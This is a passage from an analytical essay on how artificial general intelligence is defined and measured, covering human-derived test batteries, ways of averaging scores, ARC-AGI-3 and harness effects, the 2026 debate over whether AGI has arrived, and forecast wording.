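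But it sets a very high standard. Suppose ten experts each ask 200 easy questions a day for 40 working days, for a total of 80,000. To have a 50 per cent chance of answering them all correctly, the system could average no more than about one mistake per 115,000 questions. This assumes that the experts choose questions at random. If they looked for weak points, as they surely would, the system would have to be more reliable still.

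Any person would probably fail. Answering all the questions at one a minute would take her 33 working weeks, and she would make slips from boredom alone. Wason's cards or the stew on the table would usually expose a flaw within minutes. Hassabis could reply that these are tricks and that he means mistakes an expert would never make in her own field. The testers would then have to agree on which questions are fair, and an AI developer could equally call a strangely worded mathematics problem a trick.

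The test could count only flaws that testers can reproduce. That would be fairer to a person who slips because they are tired, but people would still fail, because Studdiford and Lupyan's participants tended to repeat their errors. This rule would also excuse a system that gave a dangerous wrong answer once in a thousand attempts, the kind of unreliability that worries Rabanser and colleagues.

Human testers may also overlook flaws they share. If a system gave the popular answer to the stew problem, almost everyone would agree with it. A machine that closely imitated people, including their mistakes, could therefore seem more consistent than one that reasoned better but failed in unfamiliar ways. Testers could partly avoid this by working out the correct answers in advance or by using programs to search for contradictions. But a program can ask more questions in a day than ten experts can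 in two months, so the meaning of "months to find a flaw" depends on who is searching and with what tools.

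## AI systems measured against human test scores

Psychologists have tested people's mental abilities for more than a century, and AI researchers now borrow their tests to measure how close a machine is to the human level. The result depends on which tests researchers choose, which people they compare the machine with, and how they combine the scores, even though a percentage looks more definite than a phrase such as "well-educated adult".

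### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory and g

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. He proposed that a single factor, g, for "general intelligence", underlies this pattern. Psychologists calculate g as the weighted total of test scores that accounts for as much of the variation between people as possible. This total typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of that variation, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

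Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, arranges abilities in three layers. The top layer is g. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as reasoning about new problems and using knowledge gained from experience. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as scanning a picture for a particular shape. Most major intelligence tests now follow the theory or something close to it.

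The factor g describes how people differ, not how a mind works. If every pupil in a class got the same marks, there would be no differences for g to describe, however clever the pupils were. The pattern Spearman found can also arise without a single general ability. Godfrey Thomson suggested in 1916 that each test draws on many small mental processes, and that scores rise and fall together because the tests share some of them. Suppose there are 100 independent and equally important processes, and each test uses 50 of them at random. Two tests will then share about 25, which gives a correlation of about 0.5.

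Psychologists agree that the pattern in the scores exists but still dispute whether a single capacity causes it. Testers can therefore use the theory to decide which abilities to look for, but not to infer that a machine with one of them will have the rest.

### Ten domains and two totals

Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025), on their ten domains, which come from this theory. Each domain is worth 10 points.

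| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | Discover a sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong" | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
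| Storing long-term memories | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | Notice that Napoleon never campaigned in South Africa | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each domain's points are divided among narrower abilities. In the reasoning domain, for example, induction is worth 4 points, deduction 2, understanding what other people know or believe 2, planning 1, and adapting to an unstated rule 1. GPT-5 got half the points for induction, none for adapting, and full marks for the rest.

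Hendrycks and colleagues describe types of tasks and give examples rather than setting a fixed exam, and they let anyone grade a system with the best tests available at the time. They accept that two careful graders may therefore arrive at different totals.

GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories because it did not keep learning from its experience. Developers partly make up for this by giving a model a very long record to read each time, and they let it search the internet because its recall of facts is unreliable. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". A man who cannot form new memories could manage a good deal with a diary, but he would have to reread it every morning, and it would get longer every day.

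The low marks for speed are more surprising, since GPT-5 could write a page faster than any typist. It got a point each for reading, writing and simple arithmetic, but none for seven other skills, including reaction time and moving a mouse pointer. Only 100 per cent counts as AGI, so a system with full marks for everything except moving a mouse pointer would score 99 and fail, though few people would think that this skill decides whether a system has general intelligence.

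The 57 per cent figure is also old. In August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present their definition still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the figure does not show how later models would score.

### How much a zero should count

The total is an ordinary average of the ten domain scores, so it can hide a severe weakness. A system with a total of 90 per cent and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. Hendrycks and colleagues warn of this problem and recommend reporting all ten scores along with the total.

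A geometric mean is pulled down more by low scores than an arithmetic mean is. For ten scores, it is the tenth root of their product, so a single zero makes it zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 each have at least one score of zero, so both have a geometric mean of zero, and this measure shows no progress between them.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for a compromise. He uses a family of averages in which a number, p, controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses:

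M<sub>p</sub> = ((s<sub>1</sub><sup>p</sup> + s<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup> + … + s<sub>n</sub><sup>p</sup>) / n)<sup>1/p</sup>

Here s<sub>1</sub> to s<sub>n</sub> are the scores. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which penalises uneven scores more. For a system that scores 90 in one domain and 10 in another, these means are 50, 30 and 18. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives 24 per cent for GPT-5 and 7 per cent for GPT-4. (He starts from a total of 58 for GPT-5, not 57.) He calls the quantity "coherence", but it measures how even the scores are, and a system with contradictory beliefs could score 100.

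Fourati's result depends heavily on the arbitrary small number he substitutes for scores of zero. He needs a substitute because a single zero would otherwise make the harsher averages zero or undefined. He uses a millionth of full marks, which no test could distinguish from zero, and this raises GPT-5's geometric mean from 0 to 16 per cent. Using 1 per cent of full marks would be about as reasonable, but it would raise the geometric mean to 39 per cent and Fourati's overall figure from 24 to about 36.

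The score also depends on how finely testers divide the abilities. GPT-4 got full marks in four of the five parts of general knowledge and zero in the fifth, culture, which covers current affairs and popular culture. The ordinary average of these parts is 80 per cent, but Fourati's geometric mean is 6 per cent. By the second measure, a historian who knew nothing about current affairs or popular culture would have almost no general knowledge.

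Fourati cites results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, as support. Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 per cent on it, closer to 24 than to 58. This is weak evidence, because a percentage on a test depends on how hard the questions are. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that a newer model, Claude Opus 5, scored 90.4 per cent on the same puzzles in July 2026, but that does not mean it was nine-tenths of the way to AGI.

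The right way to combine the scores depends on what the system is for. A poor memory hardly matters to a translator who handles one short letter at a time, but it could ruin the work of someone running a year-long building project. However, every average in Fourati's family equals 100 only when all ten scores are 100, so neither his choice of formula nor the equal weights can change which systems qualify.

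### Google DeepMind's plan for a human baseline

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Ryan Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a separate score for each of ten mental faculties instead of a single total. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

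This list only partly overlaps with that of Hendrycks and colleagues, although both groups drew on research into human abilities. Burnell and colleagues add metacognition and attention. They leave out speed because it depends partly on a system's hardware and network, but they want testers to record it separately. A system that was slow with a mouse but good at everything else could therefore fail under Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme and pass under Burnell and colleagues' scheme.

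Burnell and colleagues complain that earlier schemes lack robust comparisons with people. They propose giving the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. People and AI systems would get the same instructions and tools. The tasks would be kept private, and an independent organisation would check the tasks and the results. For each faculty, the testers would report what percentage of the sample the system beat.

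This specifies whom AI systems are compared with much more precisely than "well-educated adult" does, but it is still only a plan. Burnell and colleagues show three profiles, all of imaginary systems, and say that good tests are scarce for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

They describe a system above the human median in all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. That is true of each faculty taken separately, but far fewer people would be above the median in all ten, as with the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5. The factor g would then account for 55 per cent of the variation, which is typical of human tests, and only one person in eleven would be above the median in all ten. A system with this profile might not excel at anything, but it would have fewer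 weaknesses than most people.

### The rise and fall of G

David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute treated AI models like people taking a set of tests, and asked whether models that score high on one test tend to score high on the others, as people do. He collected published results for 39 models, released between 2019 and 2025, on 14 tests. More than half of the results were missing, so his main analysis covers 19 models and five tests in general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. He calls the general factor in these scores G.

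Krakauer found that G accounts for 90 per cent of the variation between models, far more than g does between people. Part of the reason is that newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything. Testing children aged five to fifteen together would produce a similar pattern, because the older ones would read better, calculate better and run faster. When Krakauer removed the effect of steady improvement over time, G's share fell to 77 per cent.

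Krakauer then looked at shorter periods. G accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77 per cent among those from April to September 2024. He thinks companies all began by training larger models on more data, and then started to specialise.

The evidence for this decline is weak. Each period had only seven models, so one or two unusual models could have changed the result. The average score also rose from 59 to 80 per cent between the periods. When most scores are near the top of a test, they have less room to differ, which can weaken the correlations even if no model has specialised. Krakauer also gives a figure of 64 per cent for later models, but it is based on only four models and four tests. His statistical checks do not confirm that a second general factor has appeared.

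Krakauer also argues that getting better at one ability means getting worse at another. After he removed G, most of the remaining correlations between tests were negative, with an average of −0.24. But removing G makes negative correlations almost inevitable. If a teacher subtracts a pupil's average mark from each of her five marks, the results add up to zero, so a pupil who is above her average in one subject must be below it in another. With five tests that contribute about equally to G, this arithmetic alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. Krakauer's negative correlations are therefore no evidence of a trade-off. The correlations that stayed positive, between competition mathematics and advanced science and between school arithmetic and programming, are more informative.

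Krakauer thinks that a claim about approaching AGI should be a claim about correlations between test scores, since psychologists define general intelligence by them. But G measures only whether the models that are better at one test are also better at the others, not how good any of them is. If five models all beat every human on five tests but ranked in a different order on each, G would be weak. It would be strong for five models that could not match a child, as long as they ranked in the same order on every test. So the fall of G, even if real, does not mean that AI systems have moved further from the human level.

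### Whether human tests measure the same abilities in machines

Tests of people work partly because human abilities are correlated. If a patient can repeat an address ten minutes after hearing it, a doctor has some reason to think the patient will also remember where he parked his car. A program that saved the address in a file would pass the same test, but the result would be no evidence that it could remember anything else. Psychologists call this a question of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure.

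Some evidence suggests that tests measure something different in machines than in people. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac studied 591 language models on 12 tests and, as Krakauer reports, found a general factor that accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation, but they described it as "achievement" rather than intelligence. It resembled knowledge acquired from past experience, and they found little sign of the ability to reason about new problems. People's scores also reflect what they have learned, but no person has learned from as much text as a language model.

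Tools create a related problem. Burnell and colleagues point out that if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its ability to search instead of its memory. They still want to test a system with its built-in tools, because people will use them together and developers may not reveal where the model ends and the tools begin. They accept the awkward consequence that the same model becomes more intelligent when someone builds better software around it.

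Researchers can check a test's validity by seeing whether it predicts anything else. Human test scores predict how well people do at school and at work, though not perfectly. Burnell and colleagues say that nobody has yet done enough work to establish what a weakness in one of the faculties they list would mean for an AI system in everyday use. Without such evidence, an AI system's test score is a less reliable guide to its other abilities than the same score would be for a person. This is a limit of the tests more than of the definition, because "can remember what happened last week" has a clear meaning even if a particular memory test is bad.

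### ARC-AGI-3

Another approach is to choose tasks that people find easy and machines find hard. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, released a test of this kind, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It consists of small computer games with no instructions, so players must find out by experimenting what the controls do and what counts as winning. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no preparation solved all 135 games, while the best AI model scored 0.37 per cent. ARC Prize later put the best score at 0.50 per cent, for Claude Opus 4.6.

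People solved every game, though perhaps no one person could solve them all. The score depends on how many actions a system takes as well as whether it wins. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), for each level a system completes, testers divide the number of actions in the human baseline by the number the system took, then square the result. If the baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 100, it scores 1 per cent for that level. Later levels count more than earlier ones.

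The testers have described the human baseline in two ways. At the launch, The Decoder reported that it was the second-best of ten people playing a game for the first time. *ARC-AGI-3* instead uses the "upper-median" player, who is close to the middle of the group. If ten people complete a level in 20, 24, 30, 36, 40, 40, 50, 60, 75 and 90 actions, and an AI system takes 48, the system scores 25 per cent against the second-best person and 69 per cent against the middle one. The baseline is set separately for each level, so the "human" the system has to match may be a different person each time.

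The squaring makes scores easy to misread, because a slightly inefficient system can score the same as one that cannot play many of the games. If all levels counted equally, a system that completed every level but took 26 per cent more actions than the baseline would score about 63 per cent. So would a system that matched the baseline on 63 per cent of the levels and failed the rest.

Researchers disagree about what the games measure. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) claims in its subtitle that "Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3". The Decoder describes an experiment that suggests otherwise. With software written for one game, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on that game but zero on an unfamiliar one. It could apparently perceive what was going on in the first game, but the software may have helped it to see what mattered, so the experiment is not conclusive.

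Practice may also affect the scores. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, up from a previous record of 7.8. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed it after the format of the games became public, and could have trained it on similar ones. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common rules before making a move, but did worse than the older model in a game that combined rules in an unusual way. ARC-AGI-3 measures how much experience a player needs within a game, but not how many similar games it was trained on. Chollet's definition of intelligence covers both.

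### One model and two scores

Whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached the human baseline on the ARC-AGI-3 games in September 2026 depended on the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7 per cent with one harness, well short of the baseline, and 99.9 per cent with another. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

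This difference in memory mattered more than extra thinking. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". That was 34 points higher than with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

The Provider Adapter arguably removes a handicap that people do not have. People playing these games remember their reasoning from one move to the next, and they would probably play worse too if they had only their notes. OpenAI made a similar case in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), about an earlier model that did much better when it could keep its reasoning.

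But a harness can also contain some of the intelligence that the test is supposed to measure, as the software written for Opus 4.6 did. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out software made for the benchmark but allows general settings that any customer can use. He admits that the scores of different companies' models may then not be strictly comparable. For example, TNW notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the older model had used the Standard harness.

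The Standard score is better for ranking models under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter score is better for judging whether a system that people can use plays as well as a person. By the Provider Adapter score, Astra is at least at human level in these games. ARC Prize says that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels. Anyone who defines AGI by such results has to specify whether the definition applies to a model alone or to a model together with its harness.

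Even the higher score leaves out some of what a human-level definition might require. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system can do any amount of computing before each move without losing marks. The run with the Provider Adapter cost about $19,000. The test also does not measure whether a player still remembers a game a week later, which is closer to the ability on which GPT-5 scored zero.

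Later results are higher still. In December, Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 per cent with a provider adapter, and that a team called Tufa Labs had won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 per cent. Competition entries face much stricter limits. According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, they have nine hours on a single graphics processor and no internet access. ARC Prize describes these entries as purpose-built. A system designed for one kind of game can evidently do well on ARC-AGI-3, so a high score does not by itself show the wide range of abilities that human-level definitions require.

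## Expert judgements on whether AGI has arrived

By 2026 some researchers and executives were saying that AGI already existed, while others who knew the same test results denied it. Four academics in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science made the most careful case that it had arrived. Their February article in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), argued that current language models have general intelligence by any reasonable standard.

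### The case that AGI is already here

They start from an informal definition of general intelligence, which appears in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, as "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". By this they mean enough breadth (abilities in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and enough depth (strong performance in each). They set no exact threshold, because they think any would be arbitrary, and rely instead on clear cases. For example, people have general intelligence, but a pocket calculator does not, even though it calculates better than anyone.

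Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, lists four things that, in their view, a system can lack and still qualify as AGI. It need not be perfect, since experts make mistakes even in their own fields. It need not master every subject, since nobody does. It also need not work the way a human mind does or surpass people. This standard is far lower than the idealised reasoner, and also lower than Hassabis's, because it does not require a system to equal both Einstein and Mozart.

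Chen and colleagues rank evidence of general intelligence in three tiers. The first, the level of the Turing test, includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a 2025 experiment at the University of California San Diego, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they took the real people for human. The second tier is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is superhuman and requires revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues say that the best models have reached the first two tiers, and that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

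Their argument has this structure:

1. Individual people have general intelligence.
2. We judge that they have it from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
3. Language models now do things at least as impressive, over a similarly wide range.
4. So, unless we hold machines to a stricter standard, language models have general intelligence too.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the first step is an assumption. In a comment on Daily Nous, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran quotes the passage in which they call the opposite view coherent but set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. LeCun holds something close to that view. They could still present their conclusion to him as a comparison, as Chen does when he tells Johnson that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". If LeCun is right about people, then neither people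 nor current LLMs have general intelligence.

The third step is more doubtful. The tiers measure how hard a system's best achievements are, whereas the definition covers almost all cognitive tasks. A machine's best achievements are a less reliable guide to its other abilities than a person's are, so a model could reach the expert tier and still not meet the definition. Chen and colleagues could answer that people's abilities are uneven too and that "almost all" allows for some gaps. But they do not say how many gaps, which we would need to know to judge an uneven system.

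They also reply to critics who object that models state falsehoods confidently, pointing out that people have false memories and biases. They argue that models do not need a body to be intelligent, citing Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Nor do they think models need to set their own goals, because an oracle that answered every question correctly, but only when asked, would still be intelligent.

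Language models need far more examples to learn from than a child does. Chen and colleagues reply that this does not matter, because a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a single year. The two masters do play equally well, but Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency of learning, and by that definition the one who learned in a year has shown more intelligence. The example therefore cannot persuade anyone who accepts his definition.

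Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, notices a similar difficulty about bodies. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but say that requiring control of a body is biased towards humans. They could avoid this by excluding bodily movement from cognitive tasks, as some other definitions do, but they would then need to say which tasks are cognitive.

### Replies to the *Nature* article

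In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus dispute both the definition and the facts. They say that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that Chen and colleagues have replaced this with good performance on tests. They think economic definitions have also weakened the term recently. The history is less clear than they suggest, because Nilsson proposed his employment test in 2005, two years before Legg and Hutter published the formal measure that Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite, although he called the goal human-level AI.

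The factual claims made by Quattrociocchi and colleagues are a more serious challenge, because someone could accept Chen and colleagues' definition but use these claims to reject their conclusion. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that models lack lasting goals, struggle with long tasks, depend on people to set up and correct their work, and become unreliable when conditions differ slightly from those of a test. A system with these limits falls short of doing almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can. However, they were describing the models of early 2026, and GPT-6 Astra's later success at unfamiliar games is some evidence that newer models cope better with novelty.

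Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years, and a report that only a minority of firms earn meaningful returns from AI. But firms can be slow to use a new technology well. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, even though the motors worked all along.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also object to treating behaviour as decisive. In one experiment, people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. They often reached the same verdict, but when the evidence was limited or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or decline to judge, while the models tended to answer confidently. Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that different processes can produce the same output. This is right, but the experimenters found the difference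 by looking at more behaviour. A tester who scored confidence as well as verdicts would find it too, so the experiment is a better argument for thorough tests than for looking beyond behaviour.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects to the second step of the argument, about judging by behaviour, but does not dispute what the models can do. Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as two black boxes that we compare by their outputs. Vannacci says that only the human mind is a black box, because engineers built language models and know that they work by predicting the next piece of text. He thinks this explains what the models do, so he sees no need to add that they understand anything. To establish AGI, he argues, we would need behaviour that a system's known mechanism could not fully explain.

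This requirement is too strong. If neuroscientists explained everything people do by the activity of their brain cells, we would not conclude that people had never been intelligent. Likewise, explaining how a calculator's circuits work does not show that it isn't adding. Vannacci says that AGI is possible in principle. But everything a machine does has some mechanism behind it, so a machine could pass his test only while its builders did not understand that mechanism.

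In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) mainly disputes the definition. He argues that it is circular if "cognitive" tasks are those that require intelligence. He also finds it too broad, because it does not distinguish intelligence from a good imitation, just as "a yellowish metal" does not distinguish gold from pyrite. Finally, he objects that it lists things intelligence makes possible, such as mathematics and science, instead of saying what intelligence is. He defines intelligence as the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another.

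The charge of circularity is the easiest to answer, since a definition can name its tasks, as Hendrycks and colleagues do. The second charge depends on whether a perfect imitation of intelligence would lack anything. Feser thinks it would, and compares AI with stage magic, which we know is only a simulation because we know the kind of methods magicians use. The comparison works better for some abilities than others. It works less well for proving theorems, because a machine that produces a valid proof has really produced one, while a magician only appears to saw a woman in half.

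Feser could accept this and say that the machine does not understand its proof. He would then mean something different by "intelligence" than Chen and colleagues do, and no test result could settle their disagreement. His third charge is limited in the same way, because a definition meant to pick out machines that can do what people do can succeed without describing the essence of intelligence.

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, gives a sharper version of the objection about imitation in comments on Daily Nous and another philosophy blog. He argues that a large enough look-up table could answer any typed question, yet nobody would call it intelligent. He accepts that such a table might have to be larger than the visible universe, but says the point is conceptual. If intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers, the example shows that a system can behave intelligently without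 being intelligent. But language models are far too small to contain such a table, so the example doesn't show that this is true of them.

Other critics doubt that the question has one answer. The blog post *Turing cycles* calls human-level intelligence a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer to Chen and colleagues' question may be yes in one sense and no in another. A commenter in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) compares the phrase with "game", which the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein thought had no single definition. The commenter says that people usually understand the word "game", but that if aliens arrived whose favourite pastime was staring at a rock, we could argue for ever about whether that was a game. This describes well what happens when people apply a word to an unfamiliar case, but they could still follow Carnap and replace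 the word with a more precise one.

Another commenter on Leiter Reports questions what "it" refers to when people ask whether it is intelligent. It could be GPT-5, all of OpenAI's models, or one conversation with one of them. The choice affects the verdict, since a single conversation may show no memory of the previous one.

### GPT-6 Astra

The argument became much more public when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that AGI had arrived. He had already said so in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, predicted that people would look back on this as about the time AGI was created, and perhaps on Astra as the model that reached it. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Brockman personally thinks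 "we're there" but that OpenAI is not officially calling Astra AGI.

Brockman did not define AGI. Reporter.gr's *OpenAI εναντίον Anthropic*, relaying the Financial Times, reports him as saying that everyone defines AGI differently and that it is now more of a concept for the company's mission. According to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, he announced the start of an AGI era but left people free to date it from Astra, its predecessor or its successor. It is hard to see what evidence could count against his claim if it is equally true of all three models.

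Marcus objected that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". He published his own ten-point definition and said that Astra met only one or two points. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was more cautious than Brockman. According to Tom's Hardware, Pachocki thinks AI can only simulate facets of human behaviour.

The strongest evidence that Astra was AGI was its near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with one of the two harnesses. On OpenAI's launch page, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation said that Astra had effectively reached "human parity on the benchmark". But ARC Prize also said that it was not claiming Astra was AGI, and had warned when it released the games that a perfect score would not prove it. These statements are consistent because ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and its games have fixed rules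 and definite goals, unlike much of what people learn to do.

Another reason for doubt is that ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with its Standard harness, and Astra scored 62.7 per cent with it. If this is a requirement for AGI, Astra fails it, whatever it can do outside the games. Someone who thinks the harness deprives the model of a memory that human players have could reasonably reject the requirement.

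Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* compares Astra with the definition in OpenAI's Charter, which is based on economically valuable work. Astra scored 59.3 per cent on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4 per cent on a test of automating multi-step work. These figures do not show whether Astra met the Charter's definition. A score of 41.4 per cent does not mean that Astra can do 41.4 per cent of the economy's work, and without human scores on the same tasks we cannot tell whether it did better or worse than a person would.

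Critics also questioned OpenAI's figures. According to TNW, the company revised five published figures after the launch. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that it changed Astra's published rate of false statements from 4.2 to 2.0 per cent and then back. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy attributed the shifting figures to "benchmaxxing", running a test repeatedly under slightly different conditions to find the best score.

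A draft for journalists had also given Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6 per cent instead of 99.9. The scores differ because ARC Prize, using the Provider Adapter for both, obtained 98.6 per cent at Astra's maximum reasoning effort and 99.9 at a lower setting. OpenAI's final figure was the best of six runs. Picking the best run makes little difference when the worst is 96.7 per cent, but it could determine whether a system close to a pass mark passes.

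The launch did not narrow the disagreement. Live Science reports that OpenAI later abandoned the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. In October Hassabis was still forecasting AGI in two to three years, which implies that Astra did not meet his definition.

### Forecasts and the wording of the question

Forecasts of AGI depend on its definition as much as claims of its arrival do. In July 2026 the forecasting website Metaculus predicted "weakly general AI" by August 2028 and the "first general AI system" by October 2032. To count as weakly general, one system must pass a typed Turing test, do well on a language test and a school mathematics exam, and learn an old Atari game. The definition for the later date has a longer and harder Turing test and adds expert knowledge, programming, and the ability to assemble a model car from instructions. The car task alone could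 account for much of the four-year difference because it requires robotics, and someone who thinks AGI doesn't need a body has little reason to include it.

The Forecasting Research Institute used a stricter definition when it surveyed a panel of experts in spring 2026. It asked about AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts' median date was 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100.

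The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, so it is earlier than an unconditional median would be. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 was 80 per cent. Someone who held both estimates would give AGI a 40 per cent chance of arriving by 2050 (half of 80 per cent), and would not reach even odds until later.

The difference between 2028 and 2050 can't be put down to wording alone. Metaculus collects forecasts from volunteers on its website, whereas the institute chose its experts, and people who volunteer to forecast AI may expect faster progress than others. Different panels can give different answers to the same question. The institute also asked superforecasters, people with very good records of predicting events, and their median date was 2047.

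Aguilera Briones cites a survey of AI researchers that isolated the effect of wording by putting different questions to similar people. The median date was 2047 for when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, meaning every occupation.

A gap of 69 years is very hard to justify. Jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job. The organisers asked when automation would be feasible, so slow adoption by employers should not explain the gap. They put the two questions to different researchers, so, as with the disease problem, no individual necessarily contradicted themselves, but as a group they gave very different answers to nearly the same question. If changing "tasks" to "occupations" can move a forecast by more than half a century,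 we can learn very little from a forecast date without the exact wording of the question.

### A procedure for judging claims

Aguilera Briones designed his framework for institutions, such as governments that want to regulate AGI, that must decide whether to accept somebody else's definition of it. They must first identify what the definition counts as an achievement, since this determines which of his five families it belongs to. Two definitions that both use the term "human-level" belong to different families if one counts what a system can do and the other counts how efficiently it learns.

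The assessor then scores the definition on five criteria for how well it could settle a public dispute. The scoring should expose choices that the wording hides, such as which humans and which tasks the definition refers to. Next, the assessor audits the people behind the definition, examining their interests, their power to revise it, who certifies that a system meets it, and whether outsiders can check. Aguilera Briones compares a definition whose author profits from the verdict to a safety standard written by the company it is supposed to regulate.

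The assessor applies the definitions to a claim and reaches a separate verdict for each family of definitions. This can show why a claim sounds more convincing than it is. Aguilera Briones's test claim is about outperforming a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and he points out that it combines a lenient measure with a demanding comparison. "Many tasks" is easy to satisfy, while "a well-educated adult" recalls the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires full marks in every domain.

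The same procedure helps in assessing the claims made in 2026. Chen and colleagues count performance, so Chollet can agree with them about every score and still deny that AGI has arrived. ARC Prize counts efficient learning and acknowledges that its games test only part of it. Brockman's remarks fail at the first step because he does not say what he is counting. His position as president of the company that sells the model would also belong in the audit.

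The framework is less useful when both sides have stated their definitions clearly, because it does not determine which family of definitions is right. Aguilera Briones does not expect it to; he wants institutions to choose a definition publicly, give their reasons, and remain able to change it. This is sensible for a regulator, which can pick a definition for its own purpose, but it would not end Chen and colleagues' argument with their critics.

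### The clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft

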